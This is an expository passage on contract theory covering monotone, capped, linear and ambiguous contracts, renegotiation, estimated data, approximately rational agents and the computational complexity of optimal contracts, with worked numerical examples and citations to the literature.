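A contract is monotone if a better outcome never earns the agent less. Number the outcomes from worst to best, and let $G_{ij}$ be the probability that action $i$ leads to outcome $j$ or a better one. We can write any monotone contract as a base payment plus a non-negative step $s_j$ for reaching outcome $j$ or better. The base payment cancels when we compare two actions, which leaves

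$$T_i - T_\gamma \;=\; \sum_{j \geq 2} s_j\,(G_{ij} - G_{\gamma j}) .$$

If $G_{ij}$ is greater than $G_{\gamma j}$ for some $j$, the principal can raise that step until the difference in pay exceeds any saving. If there is no such $j$, her best choice is to set every step to zero. In that case, the mixture's distribution is at least as good as that of action $i$ at every threshold, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. A monotone contract can therefore induce an action exactly when no mixture of the others dominates it in this sense at a lower cost. Dütting and colleagues state this test in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*.

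Suppose a manufacturer pays an inspector to test a prototype, which either passes or fails. A quick inspection costs the inspector nothing, and the prototype passes with probability 0.9. A thorough inspection costs the inspector the equivalent of 60 euros and finds more faults, so the prototype passes with probability 0.6. The manufacturer wants a thorough inspection. A monotone contract must pay at least as much for a pass as for a fail, because a prototype that passes is worth more to the manufacturer. The quick inspection costs the inspector less and makes a pass more likely, so no monotone contract induces the thorough one.

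The thorough inspection passes the ordinary cost test because its outcome distribution differs from that of the only alternative. But to induce it, the manufacturer would have to pay at least $60/(0.4 - 0.1) = 200$ euros more for a failure than for a pass. An inspector with that contract might be tempted to break the prototype, which is a good reason to require a monotone contract.

The cheapest monotone contract that induces an action may cost more than the cheapest contract without the rule. In the earlier example with six outcomes, the optimal contract paid 3.93 for an outcome worth 5 and nothing for one worth 5.2. The cheapest monotone contract for the same action pays 2.22 for the outcome worth 4.9 and 2.76 for each of the three better ones, which raises the expected payment from 2.04 to 2.56.

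The principal would do better to induce action 4 instead. She can do this at exactly its cost of 2.20 by paying 8.80 for the outcome worth 5.2, which only action 4 produces. That leaves her 2.89, only 0.06 less than the optimal contract did. The loss can be larger in other cases. Dütting and colleagues show that with $n$ actions, the optimal contract can leave the principal $n - 1$ times as much as the best monotone one.

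### Contracts with a largest payment

The cheapest contract often concentrates pay on a few outcomes and pays a lot for them, which many principals cannot do. Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, consider a hospital that hires a firm to train a program for sorting patients. The hospital has a fixed budget and wants the most accurate program it can get, while the firm can save money by using less training data. The budget caps what the hospital can pay for any outcome.

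Suppose every payment must lie between 0 and $M$. For a given mixture, the principal makes the difference in pay largest by paying $M$ for each outcome that is more likely under action $i$ and nothing for the rest. The difference is then $M$ times the total extra probability that action $i$ gives those outcomes. This total is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_\gamma) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j |p_{ij} - p_{\gamma j}| .$$

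The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The factor of one half corrects for double counting, since any probability that action $i$ adds to some outcomes must come from others. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) lists as a standard fact that this distance limits how much the expected value of a bounded payment can differ between the two distributions.

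So $A(\gamma) = M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_\gamma)$, and payments between 0 and $M$ are enough to induce action $i$ exactly when

$$c_i - c_\gamma \;\leq\; M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_\gamma) \quad \text{for every mixture } \gamma .$$

An action that passes the ordinary cost test also passes this one if $M$ is large enough. Some contract with non-negative payments induces the action, and we can set $M$ equal to the largest payment in that contract.

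In the running example at $\mu = 3$, the agent saves 1 by taking action 1 instead of action 2. The two actions' distributions are $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ apart, so the cap $M$ must be at least $1/0.4 = 2.5$. Mixtures that include action 3 need a smaller cap. If the agent takes action 3 with probability $w$ and action 1 otherwise, he saves $1 - 3w$ at a distance of $0.4 - 0.8w$ (for $w$ up to 0.5), and the ratio falls as $w$ rises. The smallest cap is therefore 2.5, which is also the smallest bonus that induces action 2.

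Saig and colleagues prove that with only two actions, the smallest cap is the difference in cost divided by the distance. In the sales case, this is $100/0.5 = 200$ euros.

With more actions, it is not enough to check each alternative separately. In the five-outcome example from the section on risk-neutral agents, action 4 costs 2/3 and actions 1, 2 and 3 are free. Their distances from action 4 are 1/2, 1/2 and 5/12, so a cap of 1.6 would be enough to deter any one of them alone. But suppose the agent takes actions 1 and 2 with probability 0.2 each and action 3 with probability 0.6. This mixture gives the middle three outcomes the same probabilities as action 4 does, and its distance from action 4 is only 1/4. The cap must therefore be at least $(2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3$. A cap of 8/3 is also enough, because the contract we found earlier pays 8/3 for the fifth outcome and nothing for the others.

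A solver can find the smallest cap if we add $M$ to the unknowns and minimise it, subject to the incentive constraints and $0 \leq t_j \leq M$. The dual multipliers give the mixture that makes a cap this large necessary.

The same test covers the earlier case of a risk-averse agent whose utility from money is bounded, if we measure the cap in units of utility.

When the principal faces both a cap and the monotone rule, the best contract against a given mixture pays $M$ for every outcome at or above some threshold and nothing below it. We then replace the total variation distance with the largest amount by which action $i$'s probability of reaching a threshold exceeds the mixture's, or with zero if it never does.

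### Caps and statistical tests

Dividing each payment in a capped contract by the cap $M$ gives a number between 0 and 1 for each outcome. We can read this number as the probability that a statistician who sees only the outcome concludes that the agent took the intended action. The statistician can err by accepting when the agent took the alternative or by rejecting when he took the intended action. The smallest possible sum of these two error probabilities is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two actions' outcome distributions. Saig and colleagues show that, with two actions, the contract with the smallest cap corresponds to the test that achieves this minimum. The cap has to be high if the outcome is poor evidence of what the agent did.

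Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, extend this to many actions and to a principal who does not know the agent's costs. A customer pays a firm for text from its best language model, but the firm could secretly use a cheaper one. The customer knows only that switching saves the firm at most $b$. Her contract must work even if every alternative saves that much, so the smallest workable cap on payments is $b$ divided by the distance from the intended distribution to the nearest mixture of the others.

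They calculated contracts for three sizes of the Code Llama model on two sets of programming problems. The models passed more often on the easier set, but the contract for that set had to pay more because the largest model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower. A pass was therefore weaker evidence that the firm had used the largest model.

In their results for conversational tasks, a lower cap on payments raised the average payment. Among monotone contracts, the one with the lowest expected payment paid an average of $4.19 per million tokens (the units in which the models produce text) and a maximum of $10.60. The contract with the smallest cap reduced the maximum to $6.16 but raised the average to $4.73. These figures are rough because they rest on estimates of electricity costs.

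### Linear contracts

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of the revenue, so $t_j = \alpha r_j$. His expected payoff from action $k$ is $\alpha R_k - c_k$. The principal would never offer more than the whole revenue, so $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

If action $i$ brings in more expected revenue than a mixture of the other actions, the extra pay the agent expects from the action is largest when he keeps all the revenue. Otherwise it is largest, at zero, when he gets none. So $A(\gamma)$ is the greater of $R_i - R_\gamma$ and zero. A mixture blocks the action if it lowers the agent's cost by more than $A(\gamma)$. A linear contract can therefore induce an action exactly when no mixture of the others has both a lower cost and a larger expected surplus.

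Suppose three actions cost the agent 0, 1 and 2 and always bring in revenue of 1, 3 and 6. The outcome reveals the action, so the principal can induce the second action by paying 1 for the outcome worth 3 and nothing for the others. No linear contract can do this, because the agent prefers the second action to the first only if his share of revenue is at least 1/2, and to the third only if it is at most 1/3. One mixture that blocks the second action takes the third action 45% of the time and the first otherwise. It costs 0.9 and yields a surplus of 2.35, while the second action costs 1 and yields a surplus of 2.

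Plotted against the share, the agent's payoff from each action is a straight line that starts at $-c_k$ and has slope $R_k$. At each share he takes the action whose line is highest. As the share rises, he moves to actions with higher revenue and higher cost, and the surplus never falls. At a share of 1 he maximises the surplus. To find her best linear contract, the principal needs to check only the shares at which he switches.

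In the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, the agent switches from action 1 to action 2 when his share reaches 1/4, and to action 3 when it reaches 1/2. Either share leaves the principal 3, compared with 3.5 under the optimal contract.

In the worst case, the principal loses much more by using a linear contract. Dütting and colleagues prove that with $n$ actions the optimal contract can earn her almost $n$ times as much as the best linear one, but never more than $n$ times. Suppose three actions always bring in revenue of 1, 10 and 100 and cost the agent 0, 8.1 and 97.2. He takes the second action only for a share of at least 90%, and the third only for at least 99%, so no linear contract leaves the principal more than 1. If she instead pays 97.2 for the outcome worth 100 and nothing otherwise, she keeps 2.8. The loss can be this large only if revenues and costs both vary widely.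 If the highest expected revenue is $H$ times the lowest, the worst-case ratio of the optimal contract's profit to the best linear one's grows only with the logarithm of $H$, and the same holds for the range of costs. Limiting the number of outcomes does not bound the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with just three.

The main advantage of a linear contract is that the agent's choice depends only on each action's cost and average revenue. Dütting and colleagues show that if the principal knows these but not the probabilities behind the averages, a linear contract gives her the highest guaranteed payoff. For any other contract, they find probabilities consistent with what she knows under which some straight-line payment schedule does at least as well. She can drop any fixed base pay from this schedule, since it does not affect the agent's choice. Their 2026 survey describes Carroll's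 similar result, that a linear contract gives the best guarantee when the principal knows some of the agent's actions but he may have others.

### Leaving open which contract applies

All the rules so far restrict which contracts the principal can offer, but she can also gain options by being vague. A construction contract may call for "superior materials" without defining them, and a university may promise promotion for excellent research without stating a threshold. In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues model such a promise as a set of contracts. The agent does not know which one will apply, and he judges each action by the contract that would pay him least for it.

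In the running example at $\mu = 1.5$, no single contract induces action 2. Suppose the principal announces that she will pay either a flat 1.25, or 2.5 for a good outcome and nothing for a bad one.

| Action | Pay under the flat contract | Expected pay under the bonus contract | Cost | Payoff in the worse case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |

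The bonus contract deters the agent from doing too little and the flat contract deters him from doing too much, so action 2 is now a best choice. It earns him 1.25 under either contract, so the principal has no reason to favour one of them later. Dütting and colleagues require this of every ambiguous contract, since otherwise the agent would have reason to expect the one that costs her less.

An ambiguous contract can include a separate contract to deter each alternative to action $i$, whereas a single contract must deter them all. Any alternative with a different outcome distribution makes at least one outcome less likely than action $i$ does. A contract that pays enough for that outcome alone deters the alternative, and the principal can scale up the contracts until they all have the same expected payment for action $i$. An ambiguous contract can therefore induce action $i$ if and only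 if no single other action has the same outcome distribution and a lower cost, which is a weaker condition than the cost test.

A long list of contracts would be hard to write or explain. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* shows that a list of at most $k$ contracts can induce an action exactly when the other actions can be divided into $k$ groups so that the intended action passes the ordinary cost test against each group on its own. The principal finds a contract for each group, then adds a constant to every payment in the cheaper ones so that all cost her the same. With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary cost test, and with $n - 1$ groups of one action each it is the condition for ambiguous contracts of any length.

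In the example with five outcomes and three free alternatives, the expected payment falls from 4/3 with one contract to 8/9 with two and 2/3 with three, where it equals the agent's cost. In general, a list of $k$ contracts earns the principal at least $1/(n-k)$ of what she could get with a list of any length, provided no outcome has negative value. But a list that is one contract too short can halve her payoff. Finding the best list is also computationally hard for most values of $k$, because she may have to search a huge number of groupings.

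Ambiguity does not help with linear contracts. If the agent will get a share of either 20% or 30%, the lower share is worse for him whatever he does, so he acts as if he will get 20%.

The method depends heavily on how the agent deals with uncertainty. If he thought the two contracts in the example equally likely, he would respond to their average, which is a single contract and cannot induce action 2. He could also protect himself by tossing a coin between actions 1 and 3. Under either contract, the coin toss earns him 1.25 and costs him 0.75, leaving him 0.5, twice his payoff from action 2. Dütting and colleagues use the minimax theorem to show that if the agent can hedge in this way, the principal gains nothing from an ambiguous contract, because she can induce the same action with an ordinary one at the same expected payment.

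### Changing the contract after the agent has acted

The parties can also agree to replace a contract. Once a risk-averse agent has done the work, the risk in his pay no longer serves a purpose, so both sides may gain by switching to a fixed sum before the outcome is known.

Renegotiation hurts the principal if she has not seen what the agent did. The agent expects her to offer him insurance once he has acted, which weakens his reason to work. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, show that she cannot induce high effort with certainty and that the agent randomises over effort levels.

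Hermalin and Katz consider a principal who sees the action but cannot prove it in court, so her new offer can depend on the action but the contract cannot. In the running example with logarithmic utility and $\mu = 3$, the cheapest contract for action 2 had an expected payment of 5.13. If the principal sees the agent take action 2, she can offer him a fixed 2.72 instead, which gives him the same expected utility. If she sees him take action 1, the contract is worth less to him, so she needs to offer only 1.

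The agent therefore gets the same utility from each action as under the original contract, so his incentives do not change. The same actions remain implementable, but the principal no longer pays for the risk. If the agent's utility has no lower limit, she can induce any action that passes the cost test for only what she would pay if she could enforce it directly.

She can now reach the first-best outcome if and only if the first-best action passes the cost test. In Sekiguchi's square-root example, the first-best action 2 fails the test when $\mu$ is between $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and 2, and renegotiation does not help her to induce it. At $\mu = 1.8$, action 2 would leave her 1.5, but the best action she can induce is action 3, which leaves her $4.5 - 1.8^2 = 1.26$. Her loss grows from nothing at $\sqrt{3}$ to almost 1 just below 2, then disappears.

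These figures assume that the agent's utility can fall below zero, as it can in Sekiguchi's general model. A true square-root utility cannot be negative, which leaves the agent a rent that renegotiation does not remove. At $\mu = 3$, for example, the principal would have to pay a fixed 1.56 for action 2 instead of 1.

The gap between $\sqrt{3}$ and 2 closes if the agent makes the new offer. Sekiguchi reports that Hermalin and Katz also showed that the parties then always reach the first-best outcome. To see why, suppose that at $\mu = 1.8$ the principal first sells the agent the project for 1.5. His contract pays him 3.5 after the good outcome and takes 1.5 from him after the bad one, so she expects 1.5 whatever he does. After acting, he offers to exchange this contract for a fixed payment equal to its expected value. She has seen his action, so she can check the figure and has no reason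 to refuse.

If the agent has taken action 2, the fixed payment is 1, which gives him a utility of 1 and just covers his cost. If he has taken action 3, the payment is 3, which gives him a utility of 1.73, less than his cost of 1.8. If he has taken action 1, he has to pay the principal 1. He therefore chooses action 2, even though it fails the cost test. Tossing a coin between actions 1 and 3 no longer helps him, because his final pay depends on which of them the principal sees.

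In practice, neither side may be able to dictate the new terms. Edlin and Hermalin studied bargaining in which each side gets a share of the gain from renegotiation. According to Sekiguchi, they found that if the first-best action passes the cost test and meets a further requirement close to the convex-hull condition, the parties still reach the first-best outcome however they divide the gain.

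## Near misses, estimated data and very large problems

An action either passes the cost test or fails it, so the test doesn't distinguish an action that barely passes from one that passes easily. In practice, inducing an action that barely passes may cost the principal far more than the action is worth to her, or require a prize she could never fund.

### Passing because of a rare outcome

At $\mu = 1.5$ in the running example, action 2 fails because a coin toss between actions 1 and 3 gives the same distribution and saves the agent 0.25. Adding a third outcome that occurs one time in a hundred makes action 2 pass.

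Suppose only action 2 can produce the new outcome. It now yields that outcome with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the good and bad outcomes with probability 0.495 each. No mixture of actions 1 and 3 produces the rare outcome, so action 2 passes the cost test. The principal can pay $1/\varepsilon = 100$ for the rare outcome and nothing for the others. The agent then expects a payment of 1 from action 2, which covers his cost, and nothing from the other actions. No contract that induces action 2 can cost the principal less, because the agent can always take action 1 for free.

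Now suppose that only actions 1 and 3 can produce the rare outcome. Each does so with probability 0.01, and their other probabilities shrink by a factor of 0.99. Action 2 passes again, since every mixture of the other two sometimes produces an outcome that action 2 never does. But the coin toss still gives the good and bad outcomes 99% of the probability that action 2 gives them. If the principal's expected payment for action 2 is $T$, the coin toss earns the agent at least $0.99\,T$ and saves him 0.25. She therefore needs $0.01\,T \geq 0.25$, so

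$$T \;\geq\; \frac{0.25}{\varepsilon} = 25 .$$

The principal achieves this minimum by paying 25.95 for the good outcome, 24.05 for the bad one and nothing for the rare one. The agent receives a rent of 24 for an action that costs him 1. If all the revenue comes from the good outcome, the principal would never offer this contract, because she could induce action 3, which brings in more revenue, for an expected payment of 1.69.

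| | Rare outcome only under action 2 | Rare outcome only under actions 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest payments (good, bad, rare) | 0, 0, 100 | 25.95, 24.05, 0 |
| Expected payment, risk-neutral agent | 1 | 25 |
| Smallest workable cap on payments | 25.94 | 25.95 |
| Expected payment, logarithmic utility | about 1.5 billion | 2.72 |
| Expected payment, square-root utility | 8.47 | 625.90 |

A cap on payments has almost the same effect in both cases. A mixture that takes action 3 slightly less than half the time saves the agent about 0.26 and is only 0.01 away from action 2. The formula for capped payments therefore requires a cap of about 26 or more. With a cap of 26, the principal who relied on the prize of 100 would have to add a bonus of about 1.87 for the good outcome, which raises her expected payment from 1 to 1.19. The payments in the other contract are already below 26.

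Risk aversion affects the two cases differently. When the rare outcome earns a prize, adding the two incentive constraints shows that the agent's utility after it must exceed the average of his utilities after the other two outcomes by at least $0.25/\varepsilon = 25$. With logarithmic utility, each extra unit of utility multiplies the payment by $e$, so the prize is about 150 billion. When the rare outcome is evidence against the agent, the principal can pay a fixed 2.72 after the good and bad outcomes and almost nothing after the rare one. An agent who takes action 2 never suffers that punishment, so it costs the principal nothing. But this contract works only because logarithmic utility has no lower limit. With square-root utility, which cannot fall below zero, she has to reward him for avoiding the rare outcome, at an expected cost of 626.

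### Warning signs in the solution

A near miss can show up in the largest payment or in the dual multipliers. In the first case above, the expected payment is modest and the multipliers sum to 1, so only the prize of 100 suggests a near miss. In the second, the multipliers on actions 1 and 3 are 50 each. The sum of the multipliers is how much the expected payment rises per unit of safety margin, the amount by which the agent prefers action 2. A margin of 0.1 raises the expected payment from 1 to 1.1 in the first case and from 25 to 35 in the second.

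The principal will usually want some margin, because the cheapest contract leaves the agent indifferent between the intended action and at least one other. If the rare outcome has a probability of 0.009 instead of 0.01, the prize of 100 is worth only 0.9 to him and he takes action 1. The same error makes him abandon action 2 in the second case.

If every payment lies between 0 and $M$, and each estimated distribution is within a total variation distance $d$ of the true one, the principal misjudges the expected pay from any action by at most $Md$. Her comparison of two actions is then off by at most $2Md$, so a contract is certain to induce the intended action if, on the estimates, the agent prefers that action to every other by at least $2Md$.

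For the prize contract with $d = 0.001$, a prize of 125 gives the required margin of 0.25. If $d$ is 0.005, no prize is large enough, because the rare outcome might be equally likely under actions 1 and 2. Even estimating a probability of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 10,000 observations.

### When the probabilities are estimates

An action fails the cost test only if a cheaper mixture of other actions matches its distribution exactly. When there are more outcomes than alternative actions, the mixtures form a thin set, like a line drawn across a triangle. An estimated distribution will almost never fall on that set, so the action will nearly always pass. With only two outcomes, an action can still fail despite small estimation errors. In the original example at $\mu = 1.5$, action 2 still fails if its estimated probability of the good outcome is 0.48 or 0.52.

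Noise can also make an action pass the test when no contract can induce it. In the sales case, no contract induces visits, because telephoning is just as effective and costs 50 euros less. Suppose the company estimates the probability of an order from its records, which show orders in 68 of 100 months of telephoning and 71 of 100 months of visits. Visits now appear to be the action most likely to produce an order, so they pass. But the bonus would have to be at least $50/0.03 \approx 1{,}667$ euros, more than three times what an order is worth. The gap of three percentage points is also well within sampling error, and visits would fail if the two figures were swapped.

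A company with such data would learn more from the smallest workable cap, the expected payment and the margin it can afford than from knowing only that the action passes the test. In their 2026 survey, Dütting and colleagues similarly list sensitivity to small input errors among the drawbacks of optimal contracts.

### How much data is enough

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, consider a principal who knows the costs of the actions but has to estimate the probabilities from samples of each one. They measure money in units such that no action has an expected revenue above 1. If every outcome has probability at least $\eta$ under every action, then

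$$\frac{3\,\ln\!\big(2n/(\eta\gamma)\big)}{\eta\, e^2}$$

samples of each action are enough to estimate every probability to within a proportion $e$, with a chance of at most $\gamma$ of going wrong. The principal then looks for the best contract on the estimates, but allows incentive constraints to fail by up to $2e$, so that errors in the estimates do not exclude the truly optimal contract. Her contract earns within $5e$ of the optimum, provided the agent will take the intended action when another would give him up to $4e$ more.

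For three actions, $\eta = 0.01$ and both $e$ and $\gamma$ equal to 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 1.1 million for each action. Even then, the payoff is guaranteed only to be within 0.25 of the optimum, on a scale where expected revenue is at most 1. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many problems will need far less data.

Very rare outcomes can make the task harder still. In a second result, the agent can do nothing special or promote one of two products, and the principal does not know which product his effort helps. Her best contract pays only when that product sells and the other does not. If sales are too rare for her to tell which product he helps, she has to pay equally for either and gets at most about 87% of the best payoff. To do better, she needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the probability of the rarest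 outcome.

Data can also describe a population of agents. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025) suppose that agents differ in their costs and outcome distributions, and that each record fully describes one past agent. The principal needs roughly $1/e^2$ records to come within $e$ of the best linear contract, and roughly $m/e^2$ to come within $e$ of the best contract with capped payments, where $m$ is the number of outcomes. If payments have no upper limit, no finite number of records is enough, because an agent too unusual to appear in them can cost her any amount.

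Most principals have much less information, since they see only the outcomes of the contracts they offer. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (2022) studies this trial and error with payments between 0 and 1. As Dütting and colleagues report, its lower bound on the principal's total loss over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{\,1-1/(m+2)}$, where $m$ is the number of outcomes, even if she always faces the same agent. Her average loss per round therefore shrinks only like $T^{-1/(m+2)}$. With ten outcomes, reducing it to 0.1 could take around $10^{12}$ rounds, ignoring constant factors.

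*Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* avoids this explosion by assuming that costlier actions lead to better outcomes and that effort has diminishing returns. In the running example, diminishing returns rule out the cases where action 2 fails. The principal offers contracts that pay $r$ if the outcome reaches a threshold. The agent raises his effort as long as another euro of cost increases his chance of reaching the threshold by more than $1/r$. By varying $r$ and counting how often the agent succeeds, the principal can learn how that chance depends on cost in a polynomial number of trials.

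The principal next adjusts the best capped contract for her estimates so that it still works if the true distributions are slightly different. But even under both assumptions, capping payments at the value of the best outcome may leave her with an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal payoff, or short of it by nearly half the best outcome's value.

A linear contract needs less data because the principal has to estimate only averages. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, extends the earlier guarantee for linear contracts to an agent with several tasks, each with its own performance measure. The principal knows the average of each measure at each level of effort, but nothing else about their distribution. For any contract she might offer, some linear contract with one rate per measure guarantees her at least as much.

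To prove this, Zuo first calculates the most that the original contract could pay on average for each level of effort, given the known averages. At the effort where this amount exceeds the agent's cost by the most, a flat surface touches the graph of these amounts from above. Used as a payment schedule, this surface induces the same effort. Under some distribution, the original contract also induces that effort at the same expected pay, so its worst case is no better than the new schedule's.

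### Agents who are only approximately rational

A contract is $\delta$-incentive compatible if no other action gives the agent more than $\delta$ above his payoff from the intended one. If the agent forgoes gains of up to $\delta$, the effect is the same as lowering the cost of the intended action by $\delta$. An action is then implementable exactly when no equivalent mixture of other actions lowers his expected cost by more than $\delta$. Action 2 at $\mu = 1.5$ therefore needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.25.

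*The Complexity of Contracts* proves that every action is implementable with any slack, however small. The proof measures slack as a proportion of pay, and the result does not hold for a fixed sum. The principal can raise the agent's pay until the amount he overlooks covers what he would gain by taking another action. For example, an agent who overlooks 1% of his pay will take action 2 for an average payment of 25, because he then overlooks 0.25.

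The principal can turn an approximate contract into an exact one by using a larger version of the payment that breaks ties. She gives the agent a fraction $\sqrt\delta$ of what she would have kept. If he switches to an action that lowers her payoff by more than about $\sqrt\delta$, his share of that loss outweighs the $\delta$ he could gain, though he may still switch to actions that hurt her less. Dütting and colleagues show that she gets at least $1 - \sqrt\delta$ times her original payoff, minus $\sqrt\delta - \delta$. For any $\delta$ up to 1/2, they also construct a problem in which she earns at least a third more from an approximate contract than from any exact one, so some loss is unavoidable.

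All this assumes that the agent's indifference to small gains works in the principal's favour. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* assumes instead that he takes whichever action is worst for her among those within $\delta$ of his best. She needs a margin of $\delta$ to be sure of getting the intended action. At $\mu = 3$ in the running example, the largest possible margin for action 2 is 0.5, so she cannot rely on getting it from an agent with a larger $\delta$.

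If the best ordinary contract earns her $\mathrm{OPT}$, with revenues and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, she can still guarantee herself at least

$$\mathrm{OPT} - 2\sqrt{\delta} + \delta .$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ she loses at most 0.19, and for $\delta = 0.0001$ at most 0.02. Her guaranteed payoff changes continuously with $\delta$ and approaches $\mathrm{OPT}$ as $\delta$ approaches zero. So a slightly careless agent lowers her payoff only a little, even though the set of implementable actions can change abruptly.

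If refusing the contract were within $\delta$ of the agent's best choice, he might refuse. Any contract that guarantees the principal a positive payoff must therefore leave him at least $\delta$, so she can get at most the largest expected surplus minus $\delta$. She can find the best such contract in polynomial time by solving $n + 1$ linear programs for each pair of actions, with one action as the agent's best choice and the other as the worst for her among those he might choose.

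### When the agent has infinitely many actions

Suppose an agent who works fully succeeds with probability 0.9. He can shirk by any amount $a$, which saves him $a$ and lowers the probability of success by $a^2$. Shirking by any amount, or by a random mixture of amounts, makes success less likely. No cheaper mixture therefore matches the outcome distribution of full effort, so full effort passes the cost test.

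Yet no contract induces it. With a bonus of $b$ for success, shirking by $a$ gains the agent

$$a - b\,a^2 ,$$

which is positive whenever $a$ is less than $1/b$. A larger bonus makes him shirk less, but never stops him. His best choice is $a = 1/(2b)$, so he shirks by 0.05 if the bonus is 10 and by 0.005 if it is 100. (The first-order approach fails to find a contract for the same reason, since the first bit of shirking saves effort but has no first-order effect on success.)

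Farkas's lemma applied to a finite list of inequalities. Here there is one for each amount of shirking, and although some bonus satisfies each of them, none satisfies them all. Rahman (2011), in *Detecting Profitable Deviations*, gives the condition that replaces the cost test. If payments must be bounded, a contract can induce action $i$ exactly when

$$\sup_{\gamma}\ \frac{c_i - c_\gamma}{\mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_\gamma)} \;<\; \infty ,$$

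where $\gamma$ ranges over all mixtures of finitely many actions, and the ratio counts as infinite if a mixture saves the agent something at zero distance. In other words, what he gains from a deviation must be at most some fixed multiple of the change it makes to the outcome distribution. In the example the ratio is $a/a^2 = 1/a$, which grows without limit as $a$ shrinks. If shirking by $a$ lowered the probability of success by $a/2$ instead, the ratio would always be 2 and a bonus of 2 would be enough.

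The same ratio gave the smallest workable cap on payments, so Rahman's condition requires that some finite cap be enough. With finitely many actions and outcomes this is automatic for any action that passes the cost test. Rahman proves the main theorem for an agent who reports private information, and shows that it fails there in a similar way when the gain from a lie is linear and its effect on the probabilities is quadratic. (With finitely many types, ruling out profitable lies that leave no trace in the data is enough.)

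A principal who approximates a continuous scale of effort with a finite list can easily fail to notice that full effort is not implementable on the continuous scale. If the list contains shirking only in steps of 0.01, a bonus of 100 makes full effort a best choice, at an expected payment of 90. Halving the steps doubles the bonus and the expected payment. If the required payments keep growing as the steps get smaller, full effort is probably not implementable on the continuous scale. The principal may do better by accepting a little shirking. With a bonus of 10, the probability of success is 0.8975, compared with 0.9 under full effort.

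### When there are too many outcomes to list

A company that sells 30 products has over a billion possible outcomes, one for each set of products that a salesperson might sell. *The Complexity of Contracts* studies this case, assuming that each action sells each product with its own probability, independently of the others. A short table of sale probabilities then describes the whole problem, but the linear program for each action has $2^m$ unknown payments, where $m$ is now the number of products. The program is too large to write down, so even a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming does not help.

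The cost test rules out few actions here. Suppose one action sells both of two products for certain and another sells neither. Choosing between them by a coin toss sells each product half the time, but never just one of them. An action that sells each product independently with probability 1/2 sells exactly one product half the time. A mixture of actions with independent sales almost never has independent sales itself, so Dütting and colleagues conclude that nearly every action passes the test. The principal still has to work out how much it costs to induce an action.

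The cheapest contract needs at most $n - 1$ positive payments, so it is short enough to write down, but it is hard to find which sets of products to pay for. The dual has only $n - 1$ multipliers but a constraint for every set. An algorithm can solve such a program if it can quickly find a violated constraint, which here means finding the set that a given mixture makes least likely relative to the intended action.

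With two actions the search is easy, because the answer is the set of all products that are more likely to sell under the intended action than under the alternative. With three or more, both the search and computing the optimal contract are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for either would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

If the number of actions is fixed, Dütting and colleagues show how to find, for any $\delta$, a $\delta$-incentive-compatible contract that earns the principal at least as much as the best exactly incentive-compatible contract, in time polynomial in $m$ and $1/\delta$. When the number of actions can grow, even getting within a constant factor of the optimal payoff is NP-hard. If the contract is allowed a slack of $\delta$ up to 1/400, it is still NP-hard to guarantee more than 65% of the payoff from the best exactly incentive-compatible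 contract.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a contract problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes a product, and each clause becomes a low-cost action under which the agent sells only sets of products corresponding to choices that break the clause. Under the intended action, the agent sells every set with equal probability. If some choice satisfies every clause, no low-cost action produces the corresponding set, so the principal can pay a large prize for that set alone and keep the entire surplus. If every choice breaks a substantial share of the clauses, a random mixture of the low-cost actions produces nearly the same distribution of sales as the intended action, and the principal has to pay the agent a large rent.

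The prize has to be $2^m$ times the agent's cost. With 30 variables, that is about a billion times his cost, paid about once in a billion trials. The contract that is hard to find is therefore an extreme form of the prize contract at the start of this section. The proof does not show that a principal with a modest cap on payments faces the same difficulty.

A principal can avoid the search by using a simpler contract that pays a separate commission on each product. She then has only $m$ payments to choose and can find the best ones in polynomial time. Such a contract can induce an action unless some mixture of the other actions sells every product at least as often at a lower cost. In the worst case, though, the best commissions earn her only about $1/n$ of what the optimal contract would.

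With slack $\delta$, a contract that pays a single percentage of revenue guarantees a share of the largest possible surplus that depends on $\delta$ but not on the number of actions or products. For $\delta = 0.1$, the formula in *The Complexity of Contracts* gives a guaranteed share of only about 6%.

### When there are too many actions to list

In later papers, the agent can choose any subset of $n$ tasks, so he has $2^n$ possible actions. In *Combinatorial Contracts* (2021), the project either succeeds or fails, so the principal need only choose what share of the value of success to pay him. As with any linear contract, she needs to check only the critical values, which are the shares at which he switches to a different set of tasks. She can find the best share in polynomial time if the tasks are gross substitutes, a condition that rules out tasks that are useful only together. For the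 wider class of submodular problems, in which each task adds less the more tasks the agent already does, finding the best share is NP-hard.

*On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) strengthens this result by showing that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum for submodular problems, unless P = NP.

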